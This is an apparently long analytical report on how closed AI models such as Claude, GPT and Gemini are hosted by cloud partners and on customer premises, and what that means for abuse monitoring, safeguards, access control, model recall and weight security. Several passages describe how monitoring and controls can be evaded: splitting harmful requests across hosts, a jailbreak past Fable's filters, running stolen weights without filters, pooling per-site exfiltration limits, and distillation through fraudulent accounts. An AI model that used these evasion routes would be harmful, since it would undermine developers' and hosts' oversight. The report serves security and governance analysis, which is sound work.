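| Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, through the cloud company's login | Anthropic or the cloud company |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, sometimes after Anthropic nominates the customer | AWS |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
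| Claude in an AI Factory | Automatic checks on site | AWS | The customer | AWS or the customer |
| Gemini at an air-gapped site | Whoever runs the site | Whoever runs the site | The customer | Whoever runs the site |
| Customer-operated copy | The customer | The customer | The customer | The customer |

Google-managed Claude probably belongs with Bedrock, since Google runs the model and governs the data.

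### Monitoring

Anthropic handles every prompt and answer on its own API, so it can search them for signs of abuse. It can do the same on the Claude Platform on AWS, where customers accept Anthropic's terms for the use of their data. It keeps the text for 30 days for its most capable models, because some misuse is not visible in a single exchange. For example, somebody who wants a hacking tool could ask for harmless-looking parts of it in ten conversations, and only a person or program that sees all ten would notice.

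Bedrock's monitoring rules changed twice in 2026. Until early June, monitoring was fully automatic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Programs called classifiers labelled prompts and answers with a type of harm and a level of confidence. AWS used these labels to look for repeated violations and could share them with the model's developer, but it did not store the text or let anyone read it. Anthropic could therefore have learned that many Bedrock customers seemed to be asking about malware, but could not have read their questions.

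This changed on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers could use either model on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have its staff review them. AWS warned customers that their data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary".

Many customers had chosen Bedrock to avoid sharing inference data with Anthropic. Securosis (2026), a security research firm, argued that without the old guarantee Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quoted a German practitioner who called the change a "deal breaker". It also reported a problem for American healthcare companies, which need a special contract with any company that handles patients' data. Many had one with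 AWS but not with Anthropic.

By November, AWS had taken over the reviewing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Fable must let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them. AWS sends nothing to Anthropic, and the setting from June still exists but no longer causes any sharing.

AWS now treats models on the same service quite differently:

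- For Fable, AWS keeps all traffic and runs automatic checks on it later. Its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag.
- For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically.
- For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, even if the customer's settings would allow it to.

Anthropic cannot monitor Fable's traffic on AWS itself, but it made human review a condition of access, so AWS does the reviewing. Anthropic learns less this way than it would by reviewing the text itself. In June, it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that keeping customers' data lets it study and defend against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. If somebody invents a new jailbreak on Bedrock, AWS's reviewers have to recognise it and describe it to Anthropic without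 passing on the customer's text. AWS's November rules don't mention sharing the classifier scores either, at least in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud.

Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI's models on Azure. It keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them, but OpenAI cannot. Customers who have highly sensitive data, or who don't have the right to let Microsoft read it, can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which avoids storage and human review.

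In late 2024, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* restricted this exemption to partners and "managed customers", who work with a Microsoft account team. By April 2026, Microsoft was warning that some advanced models might have stricter criteria, and that detection could be less accurate without human review. The restriction means that the customers with the least monitoring are mostly ones Microsoft knows well. This makes sense if most abuse comes from strangers, but it helps less against a rogue employee or someone using a stolen account.

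Google seems to have tightened its rules at about the same time as AWS. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list changes made on 2 June to its abuse monitoring documentation, including details about logging requests and responses for models like Claude Mythos and Opus.

Misuse is easier to hide when monitoring is divided among hosts. Someone who asks for three parts of a hacking tool on Bedrock, three on Google Cloud and four on Anthropic's own API leaves an incomplete record with each company. Each may see too little to become suspicious.

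### Privacy and detection

Hosts promise customers that nobody will look at their data, but they also promise developers that they will catch people who misuse the model, and they cannot fully keep both promises. AWS accepts this when it describes Bedrock's zero operator access as "subject to" its abuse detection for particular models.

Automatic checks seem to offer a way out, since a program can read a prompt without any person seeing it. The difficulty is that abuse is rare. Suppose that a service receives a million requests, of which ten are abusive, and that its classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. (These numbers are invented.)

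999,990 harmless requests × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

9 real cases ÷ 1,009 flagged requests ≈ 0.9 per cent

If the host suspended everyone the classifier flagged, it would suspend over a hundred innocent customers for each guilty one. A person or a better, more expensive program therefore has to check the flagged requests, and the host has to store the text long enough for that check.

Anthropic's latest approach is to have customers store and review their own Claude logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of an association of large financial institutions worked with the company on the scheme for months. The association's president listed the questions they wanted to settle, including who holds the data and the keys, and when a human may look at the data.

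According to the consultancy Enterprise DNA (2026), records of what a customer's staff do with Claude under the scheme are stored in the customer's own cloud storage and encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automatic checks still run, but they send warnings to the customer's security team instead of to Anthropic.

This was not yet complete on Bedrock in November. AWS said the programme "plans" to let customers use their own keys and storage there. Until 31 December 2026, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention. For a while, some of the largest users of one of Anthropic's most capable models were therefore monitored less than a small company would be.

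If a bank employee uses Claude to prepare a fraud, the bank's security team has good reason to stop it. Monitoring that sends warnings only to the customer is much weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model. A state agency that tells its staff to break into foreign networks will ignore the warnings, and nobody outside the agency will receive them.

AI Factories raise the same problem. The automatic safety checks run in the customer's building, and according to Clubic, neither AWS's staff nor the models' developers should be able to access the data there.

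This seems to conflict with the rules for Fable, which some AI Factories will also offer. On Bedrock in the cloud, AWS must be able to read Fable traffic that the classifiers flag. If AWS cannot read anything in an AI Factory, the customer's own staff might review the flagged traffic, as under the scheme for banks. Or AWS might make an exception to zero operator access at sites that run Fable. A customer that wants Fable on site should ask which arrangement applies.

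When the customer runs the model itself, there is no conflict because the developer has not promised to detect misuse. The developer does not see how the model is used, and learns about abuse only if the customer or a victim reports it.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Every copy of a model starts with the refusals it learned in training, whoever the host is. Filters are separate programs that do not come with the weights, so the host has to install them and keep them running.

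Fable 5 relies heavily on separate programs as safeguards. At its launch, harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health went to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead. On AWS, if the safeguards blocked a request partway through a conversation, the customer paid Fable's price for the tokens before that point and Opus's lower price afterwards.

The same announcement described Mythos 5 as "the same model without these limits", available only to a small group of vetted customers. If that is exact, the most important difference between Fable, which almost any company can use, and Mythos is the software around the weights. AWS has both models, so this gives it nothing new. It matters more at a customer's site that has only Fable, because anyone who stole the weights there and ran them without the filters would in effect have Mythos.

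Anthropic said in its June statement that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but that somebody will probably find one eventually. Its strategy is to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch successful ones through monitoring. On Bedrock, both parts of this strategy depend on AWS.

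Anthropic also needs the hosts' help when it repairs a safeguard. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's filters. Anthropic added a new filter for that one technique, according to Tom's Hardware, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

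A filter is much easier to send to a host than a new model, but someone still has to install it everywhere the model runs. Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, while customers of the partner clouds waited longer. The companies gave no reason for the delay, but they may have needed the time to install and test the filter on each cloud.

Hosts don't always reproduce the developer's safeguards exactly. In November, Anthropic's guide to one of Bedrock's entry points said that customers who want a blocked request to go to another model must write that step into their own programs. The inconvenience is small, since the filter can still block the request, but it shows that a safeguard can have several parts, some of which may be missing from a host's copy.

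On Azure, Microsoft lets all customers choose how severe content must be before its filters act. Microsoft also decides which customers may turn the filters partly or completely off. Those it approves can use OpenAI's model with little protection beyond the model's trained refusals.

In an AI Factory, AWS runs the filters and can presumably update them through the cloud region that manages the site. If a customer runs the model itself, the developer can offer a new filter, but the customer can ignore it.

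### Deciding who may use the model

For most models, customers need little more than an account and a means of payment to get access. AWS gave customers access to Fable 5 gradually, depending on how much they already used Bedrock, but it intended to include every account.

The procedure for Claude Mythos Preview was much stricter. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, only customers invited to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for the model, could use it. Each customer had to set up a separate AWS account solely for the model. Anthropic sent the account number to the Bedrock team, which usually added it to the list of permitted accounts within 24 hours. The model was available in only one region, in Virginia.

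Anthropic chose the customers here and AWS carried out its choice. This gave Anthropic nearly as much control as it has over its own API, even though AWS ran the model. It worked because there were few enough customers to consider each one individually. Later Mythos models on Bedrock require "verification", which could mean the same procedure or a lighter one.

AWS announced at its annual conference in December 2026 that Bedrock would also offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber (クラウド Watch, *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ*, 2026). AWS already limits OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity models to eligible customers, so access to GPT-6 Cyber will probably be restricted too. As with Mythos Preview, it matters a good deal whether OpenAI or AWS decides who is eligible.

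A host may also have to remove customers after admitting them. If AWS finds signs of abuse, it emails the address on the account to ask for an explanation. It can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't reply. Microsoft also usually gives customers a chance to explain and fix the problem, except when the abuse is severe or keeps happening.

Anthropic cannot easily remove a Bedrock customer on its own, because it sees neither the prompts nor the account's logs. Someone banned from Anthropic's own API could open an AWS account and use Opus again there. AWS would have no reason to object unless the two companies compare lists of banned users, and they have not said publicly whether they do.

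As is normal for business software, the customer of an AI Factory decides which of its employees can use the model, and possibly which other organisations. AWS may know only that a ministry has the site, not which departments use Claude or what they use it for.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US export-control order in June 2026 showed what it takes to withdraw a model from several clouds. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States.

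The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak. Anthropic complied, although it thought this was a misunderstanding. It had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too.

The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Checking would have been even harder on a partner cloud, because AWS knows which company owns an account but not the nationality of everyone who uses that company's programs.

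On Bedrock, Anthropic could not turn the models off itself. InfoQ reports that AWS updated its launch announcement the same day to say that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users. Other Claude models stayed available.

The exact date Fable disappeared from the other clouds is less clear. Google Cloud's release notes record its arrival on 9 June but not its removal, though they mainly list new features. On 30 June Anthropic promised to "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry", so all three must have stopped serving it by then. The evidence supports a withdrawal on the same day at AWS, and at some point during the suspension at Google and Microsoft.

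Restoring access took longer than withdrawing it. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to the partner clouds later, so customers who could use only Bedrock were without it for more than 18 days.

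This is good evidence that a developer can get a model withdrawn quickly from a large partner cloud. But the conditions were about as favourable as possible, because all the companies were American, the government had given an order, and the hosts had a valuable relationship with Anthropic to protect. The case doesn't show what would happen if a host thought the developer was wrong, or if the host's own government told it to keep the model running.

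Revoking access to a model does not delete its weights. AWS said only that it had been asked to stop people using the models. Its copies probably stayed in place, which would make it easier to restore access once the controls ended. If the problem had been with the weights themselves, Anthropic would have had to rely on AWS to find and delete every copy. It could not have checked that AWS had done so, because it has no access to the accounts where the copies are stored.

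No AI Factory offered Claude in June 2026. If a similar order came now, AWS could presumably revoke access through the region that manages the site, much as it did in the cloud. But a bank in Turkey, for example, would have bought the system partly to avoid depending on machines abroad, and nearly all its staff would count as foreign nationals under the order.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

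A few months before the suspension, Anthropic had a different dispute with the US government. The Defense Department wanted a version of Claude without the guardrails that prevented its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic declined to supply one. In February 2026 the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using its products.

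The disagreement was about what the military should be allowed to do with Claude, but it is also relevant to who controls a copy of the model after delivery. On a classified network, a developer needs the government's cooperation to monitor traffic or log in to change anything. The developer can still decide what to put in the model before delivery and whether to deliver another one.

The department has a reasonable argument that a military customer should not depend on a supplier who may refuse a lawful request during a crisis. The argument holds even if the supplier cannot interfere with the copies already in place, because those copies will soon be out of date. Anthropic can answer that refusing to build a product is not the same as sabotaging one, and that a customer who dislikes the limits can buy something else.

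The department's request for a different version suggests that it could not easily remove the guardrails from the copy it had, though it may have asked only to respect its contract. The department itself ended its use of Claude by forbidding its staff and partners to use it, so the dispute is weak evidence that Anthropic could have switched off the deployed model.

### Recalling a copy with no network connection

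A developer cannot send a command to an air-gapped copy of its model. If Google wanted to withdraw Gemini from an air-gapped site, it could ask the customer to delete the model or send someone to do it. Both need the customer's consent, because the customer controls access to the site. Even a customer who agrees cannot easily prove that no copy remains.

The alternative is to make the copy stop by itself. Google already does this with the connected version of Gemini, which shuts down if it loses contact for more than 30 minutes. An air-gapped version could use a licence that expires unless someone brings in a new one on a drive, perhaps with the software updates. The developer could then withdraw the model by not issuing new licences.

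How quickly this works depends on how long each licence lasts. Suppose that every site renews its licence every 90 days, that the renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, and that the government suspends the model for 18 days, as it did with Fable 5. A site is affected only if its licence runs out during those 18 days:

18 ÷ 90 = 0.2

Four sites in five would keep using the model as before. To stop them all within a day, the developer would have to issue a new licence every day, and someone would have to carry it into every site. Daily deliveries would leave the customer little reason to avoid a network connection.

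An expiring licence also needs a clock that the customer cannot change, because an administrator can set back the date on an ordinary computer. The protected part of the machine would have to keep its own time or count how many times it has started, and it would have to resist tampering by people with physical access to the hardware.

Many customers would not accept such a short licence. They choose an air gap so that the model will keep working when the network is down or relations with the supplier are bad, and an army would especially object to a system whose licence could expire during a war. A longer licence suits these customers better, but the developer may then need months to withdraw the model.

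## How many organisations hold the weights, and whether this makes theft likelier

When more organisations store a model, it is harder to recall and a thief has more places to look for it. No developer publishes a list of everyone who has its closed weights, but a partial list can be compiled from public statements. In the table, an organisation holds a model's weights if the file is on its machines or in its building, whether or not its staff can read it.

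| Developer | Outside holder | Arrangement | Since | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AWS | Hosts Claude on Bedrock and supplies machines that Anthropic operates | 2023 or soon after | Confirmed |
| Anthropic | Google | Hosts Claude and supplies machines that Anthropic operates | By 2025 | Confirmed |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Supplies machines that Anthropic operates | 2026 | Confirmed |
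| Anthropic | AI Factory customers | Vendor-operated on-premises copy | December 2026 | Announced |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Licence and hosting | By 2020 | Confirmed |
| OpenAI | AWS | Hosts models on Bedrock | April 2026 | Confirmed |
| OpenAI | Google | Machines for OpenAI's own service, later also hosting | 2025 | Probable |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Oracle | Machines for OpenAI's own service | By 2025 | Probable |
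| OpenAI | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Probably a customer-operated copy | By August 2025 | Confirmed |
| OpenAI | AI Factory customers | Vendor-operated on-premises copy | December 2026 | Announced |
| Google | Google Distributed Cloud customers | On-premises copy, connected or air-gapped | August 2025 | On sale, number of sites unpublished |
| Google | Cirrascale | Gemini in Cirrascale's data centres | 2026 | Announced |
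| xAI | Dell's customers | On-premises copy | 2026 | Announced |
| Mistral | Unnamed licensees | Customer-operated copy | By January 2024 | Confirmed, number unpublished |
| Mistral | Cloud companies | Hosting or resale | Unpublished | Probable |

"Confirmed" means the developer or the holder has described the arrangement publicly. "Probable" means the weights almost have to be there for the service to work as described. "Announced" means a company has offered or planned the arrangement, but nobody has confirmed a working copy.

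Anthropic and OpenAI each have three confirmed holders. Including probable holders would bring OpenAI's total to six. The xAI row may well be incomplete, because a cloud company can sell a model without saying whose machines run it.

The number of companies hosting OpenAI's models grew quickly in 2026. In April, Claude was the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds, according to Anthropic (2026). Six months later, OpenAI's models were on all three as well, though only in private preview on Google's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now each store closed models from both developers, so a serious breach at any one of them could expose both developers' models.

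### Organisations, sites and copies

The number of organisations that hold the weights is a poor guide to the number of sites or copies. Los Alamos and AWS each count as one organisation. Los Alamos has announced OpenAI's models on only one of its supercomputers, whereas AWS has data centres around the world, and a busy data centre runs many copies of a popular model.

Bedrock's routing gives a minimum number of sites that hold Claude's weights. Customers can call Claude through one entry point from 27 regions, and seven of these can process a request without passing it on, so those seven must have the weights. AWS also has a deployment account for Anthropic in every Bedrock region, but this is weaker evidence because the account need not contain a particular model.

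A current Claude model with this routing in all seven regions is therefore in at least seven places. The minimum is lower for models with fewer such regions, and it was one for Claude Mythos Preview, which Bedrock offered only in Virginia. The real number could be much higher, because the other 20 regions may also have copies and each region has several data centres.

A list of regions where customers can buy a service is not enough to count the organisations that hold the weights. When the Claude Platform on AWS launched, TechInformed reported that it was available in regions including London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Sydney. But Anthropic was still processing the data outside AWS's boundary, so the list didn't show where the weights were.

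The number of copies is harder to estimate. Anthropic said in April that it used more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. If half of them served customers and each running copy needed 100 chips (both figures are invented), there would be 5,000 copies in memory at once:

500,000 chips ÷ 100 chips per copy = 5,000 copies

No developer publishes how many copies of its weights exist. That number probably matters less than how many organisations and sites hold them, because copies in one data centre share the same guards, administrators and login system, while copies in separate buildings would not.

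### Why more holders could mean more risk

More holders seem to mean more risk, given two premises. The first is that each new holder adds people and machines that could leak the weights, such as administrators, repair technicians, contractors and a login system that may be badly configured. The second is that one leak is enough, because nobody can recall weights once they are public, as the miqu leak showed.

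Suppose that the first holder has a probability p₁ of leaking the weights in a given year, the second p₂, and so on. The first holder then has a probability of 1 − p₁ of keeping them safe. If the holders' failures are independent, multiplying these terms together gives the probability that nobody leaks the weights. The probability of at least one leak is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

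Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the following figures are invented:

Three holders at 1 per cent each: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3.0 per cent

Eight holders at 1 per cent each: 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7 per cent

Eight holders, seven at 1 per cent and one at 10 per cent: 1 − 0.99⁷ × 0.9 ≈ 16.1 per cent

Going from three careful holders to eight adds nearly 5 percentage points to the chance of theft. Replacing one of those eight with a careless holder adds over 8 more. A developer may therefore reduce the risk more by turning down one careless host than by turning down several careful ones.

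The assumption of independence is wrong, though, because several hosts may use the same chips or inference software, and one flaw could expose them all. If each holder's probability of a leak stays the same, the total probability of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives, because leaks tend to happen together. If eight holders each had a 1 per cent risk and always failed together, the total risk would be only 1 per cent.

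The total probability of theft is at least the largest individual probability and at most the sum of them all, however the failures are related. In the example with the careless holder, it is between 10 and 17 per cent. Correlation can therefore reduce the effect of adding holders, but it cannot cancel out the risk from a careless one. A shared flaw may also raise every holder's own probability, which would make the invented 1 per cent too low.

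Thieves also choose their targets. A group that can make only one serious attempt will probably attack the holder it thinks is weakest. Adding another well-guarded data centre therefore makes little difference to the risk from such a group, but adding a poorly guarded one may give it a target it can breach.

A large cloud company may be better at security than the developer, which could make outside hosting look safer. This is true only if the cloud's copy replaces the developer's. Suppose that the developer has a 5 per cent chance of leaking the weights and the cloud company has a 1 per cent chance. Moving the only copy to the cloud would reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 1. But if the developer also keeps its own copy, the risk rises:

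1 − (0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 6.0 per cent

Developers keep their own copies of the weights for research and for their own services, but often on the same cloud companies' machines. Anthropic calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider, so Amazon's data centres would hold Claude's weights even if Bedrock did not exist. Bedrock adds sites, and accounts that Amazon's staff control, not Anthropic's, but no new company gets the weights. The extra risk is therefore probably smaller than the formula would give for a new holder.

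This reply does not apply to customers' own data centres, because no developer trains its models at Akbank or at a company that licenses a model from Mistral. Each such customer is therefore a new holder of the weights. More holders make theft likelier if everything else stays the same, but the big clouds probably add less to the risk than their number of copies suggests, while a few small holders with poor security could add much more.

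### RAND's attack routes and security levels

For RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights, researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They identified 38 ways to attack an organisation that holds weights, and found real attacks of the vast majority of these kinds.

Some of these routes become more useful to a thief when other organisations hold the weights. The thief can target an extra copy with weaker protection, as attackers did when they got into Uber's data through backups kept in a less secure environment. The thief can also go through a supplier that has access. In 2022, hackers broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through one of Okta's suppliers, and gained access to 366 of those companies.

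Physical attacks matter most for copies on customers' premises. In London, criminals posing as night-time cleaners installed devices that recorded typing on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. A developer whose model runs in a ministry or state-owned company abroad has to consider what would happen to the model if the government there changed.

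The experts generally regarded insiders as a significant risk, and agreed more about this than about most of the exotic attacks. They disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND then set out five security levels, each for a more capable attacker. It presents their requirements as benchmarks, not as a formal standard.

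| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about copies and hosts |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud data centres are acceptable |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers looking for an easy target | Weights stay on servers, and the organisation either prevents copies that break its security rules or regularly searches its network for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations, and no third-party service with access to the weights |
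| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate protected set-ups, which standard cloud services probably cannot provide |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the full weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, should approve each copy. It also suggests that no other organisation should use the machines that store the weights. A developer that gives its model to a host would find this level hard to meet unless the host's staff cannot read the weights. A host with effective confidential computing might satisfy RAND's rule, because the rule is about access.

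How much a large cloud protects the weights therefore depends on the attacker. RAND says that organisations gain a good deal of protection simply by using modern cloud providers, which is true for a small developer worried about amateurs. But ordinary cloud hosting is not enough against states, and a developer worried about them needs the same expensive precautions at every additional host.

One of RAND's precautions also becomes weaker as sites multiply. For SL4, it suggests a hardware limit on how much data can leave a protected set-up in a year, for example 5 per cent of the size of the weights. A thief at one site would then need decades to copy the model. But if seven sites each had a separate limit of 5 per cent, a thief inside all seven could take a different part from each:

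7 × 5 per cent = 35 per cent

RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in some models that use only part of their weights for each token, as Kimi K3 does. This attack is unlikely because breaking into seven sites is much harder than breaking into one, but a developer that relies on such limits should set them for all its hosts together.

Developers do not publish which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't separate the developers' own systems from their hosts'. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes to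 make SL5 a standard that companies could adopt.

In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the framework to the methods that developers use to build better models, but did not replace the levels for weights. They consider weights easier to protect because a company can keep them on a few secured servers, while its methods are also in documents, conversations and researchers' heads.

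They also note that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods used to develop the model. A theft from a host could therefore help a competitor build its own next model as well as copy the stolen one. Someone who stole a model from Bedrock might also get the training software that AWS stores with it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

In November 2025, Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised more security than its cloud partners could provide. The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time committed the company to strong protection against corporate espionage teams, among other attackers.

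Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. The promise covers corporate espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because the policy makes no exception for them.
2. Claude's availability in many cloud regions suggests that the weights are in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude. The company could alter its access logs, or send a new copy of the model to a different machine from the one Anthropic expected.
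4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without great difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably breaking its own policy.

He did not call this reckless, and said he wasn't sure good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. His complaint was that the company had made a promise it could not keep.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to a May 2025 change that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the policy.

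Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also thought the scenario was outside the policy. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. He was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought protection against most opportunistic attackers was enough to deal with them.

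Much of the discussion was about who counts as an insider. Habryka estimated that Anthropic's reading of the term could include 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought most people with such access worked at Anthropic. He later said that, in his view, the attackers covered by the policy included partners' employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them.

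This leaves a factual disagreement about whether people with physical access to the machines can extract the weights. Habryka cited the confidential-computing paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and took its recommendations as a sign that existing data centres fell short of them. That autumn's attacks on Intel's and AMD's chips support his view of what is physically possible on those chips, but not on Amazon's Nitro. Clinton's reply includes no technical detail that outsiders could use to check his claims.

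His claim about Microsoft was premature. He took the announcement of Claude in Foundry that day to mean that the weights were going to Microsoft's data centres, but the option to run Claude on Azure's machines came only in 2026. He also suspected that Microsoft's data-centre security was weaker than Amazon's or Google's, though he said he was not confident of this.

The scenario also requires an executive with a reason to order the theft. Habryka estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile in the following year. Even that seems high for Amazon, which can already sell the model and would be risking both its investment in Anthropic and Anthropic's spending on AWS. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before adding another $5 billion in April 2026, when Anthropic also committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology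 over ten years.

Habryka makes a better case that such a theft is possible than that it is likely. A dishonest employee or a foreign spy at a host seems a more realistic danger, because neither would need an executive's approval or lose much if the partnership ended. Anthropic's promise would not have covered the spy on either reading, since the policy excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

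### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor may not need the weights. RAND's list of attack routes includes two that use only the model's answers. In one of these, model extraction, an attacker tries to calculate the weights from a large number of answers. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models this way through ordinary API access, but RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether anyone could recover a whole model.

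The other route is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that wants its model to write better code could send thousands of programming problems to Claude and train its model on the solutions. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude without permission. It said they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account:

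16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667

A busy programmer might send as many requests, so an account of this size may not look suspicious by itself. A company has to compare many accounts to notice that they belong to one operation.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, placed it in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The technique is standard, and the accusation of fraud depends on the false accounts and the broken terms. The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much the three companies' models improved.

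Distillation gives a competitor less than theft does. A thief gets the whole model and can run it without further training. To distil it, a competitor needs a model of their own and the computing power to train it, and they usually get a weaker imitation that may be good only at the tasks they asked about. But they don't have to bribe an administrator or open a server, and if their accounts are closed they can try again with new ones.

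Protecting the weights does little to stop it. If the average answer in Anthropic's case was 1,000 tokens long (again an invented figure), with about four bytes of text per token, the answers came to roughly 64 gigabytes:

16 million answers × 1,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 64 gigabytes

That is a small fraction of the size of a very large model, and it leaves the server as ordinary replies to customers. Confidential computing would protect these replies in the same way as any other replies.

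For detecting distillation, the number of companies that run a model matters more than the number that store it. When Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft's machines, it can compare the traffic with that on its own API. It cannot do this with Bedrock, where Amazon runs the model, so a competitor that splits its questions between Bedrock and Anthropic's API is harder to spot. In an AI Factory, warnings of distillation may go only to the customer, who could be the one distilling Claude.

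## What company policies and laws require of copies held by others

A rule about weight security can apply to a company or to the weight files themselves. If it applies to the company, it may cover only that company's own network and exclude copies in an AWS account or a bank's data centre. A rule that applies to the files makes the developer responsible for every copy, whoever stores it. Most existing rules place duties on developers, so whether they cover a host's copy depends on how far those duties extend.

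### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of promises about catastrophic risks. The company has revised it eight times. The version of 14 May 2025, the last before a complete rewrite, dealt directly with partner hosts.

That version sorted safeguards into levels, with ASL-2 as the default. A model had to meet ASL-3 if, for example, it could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. ASL-3 combined a Deployment Standard against misuse with a Security Standard against theft. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under both standards, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

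Both standards ended with the same clause, which required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the other criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", where the safeguards might be different. This clearly covered a copy of Claude on Bedrock. The clause allowed AWS to use different safeguards from Anthropic's, as long as Anthropic could show that they met the same criteria.

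The criteria were broad. To prevent misuse, Anthropic needed several layers of defence, monitoring, quick repairs after a jailbreak, and tests by people trying to get past the safeguards. To prevent theft, it expected to use physical security, encryption and limits on access to the weights, and it had to plan for independent tests by expert attackers. Anthropic can arrange such tests on its own systems whenever it likes, but it presumably needs a host's permission to test the host's systems.

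The clause only required documentation, and most of that stayed private. The evidence went into a report for Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They decided whether it was good enough and shared their decision with the board. The public got a summary, so a Bedrock customer could know that Anthropic had promised to consider AWS's environment but not what it had concluded.

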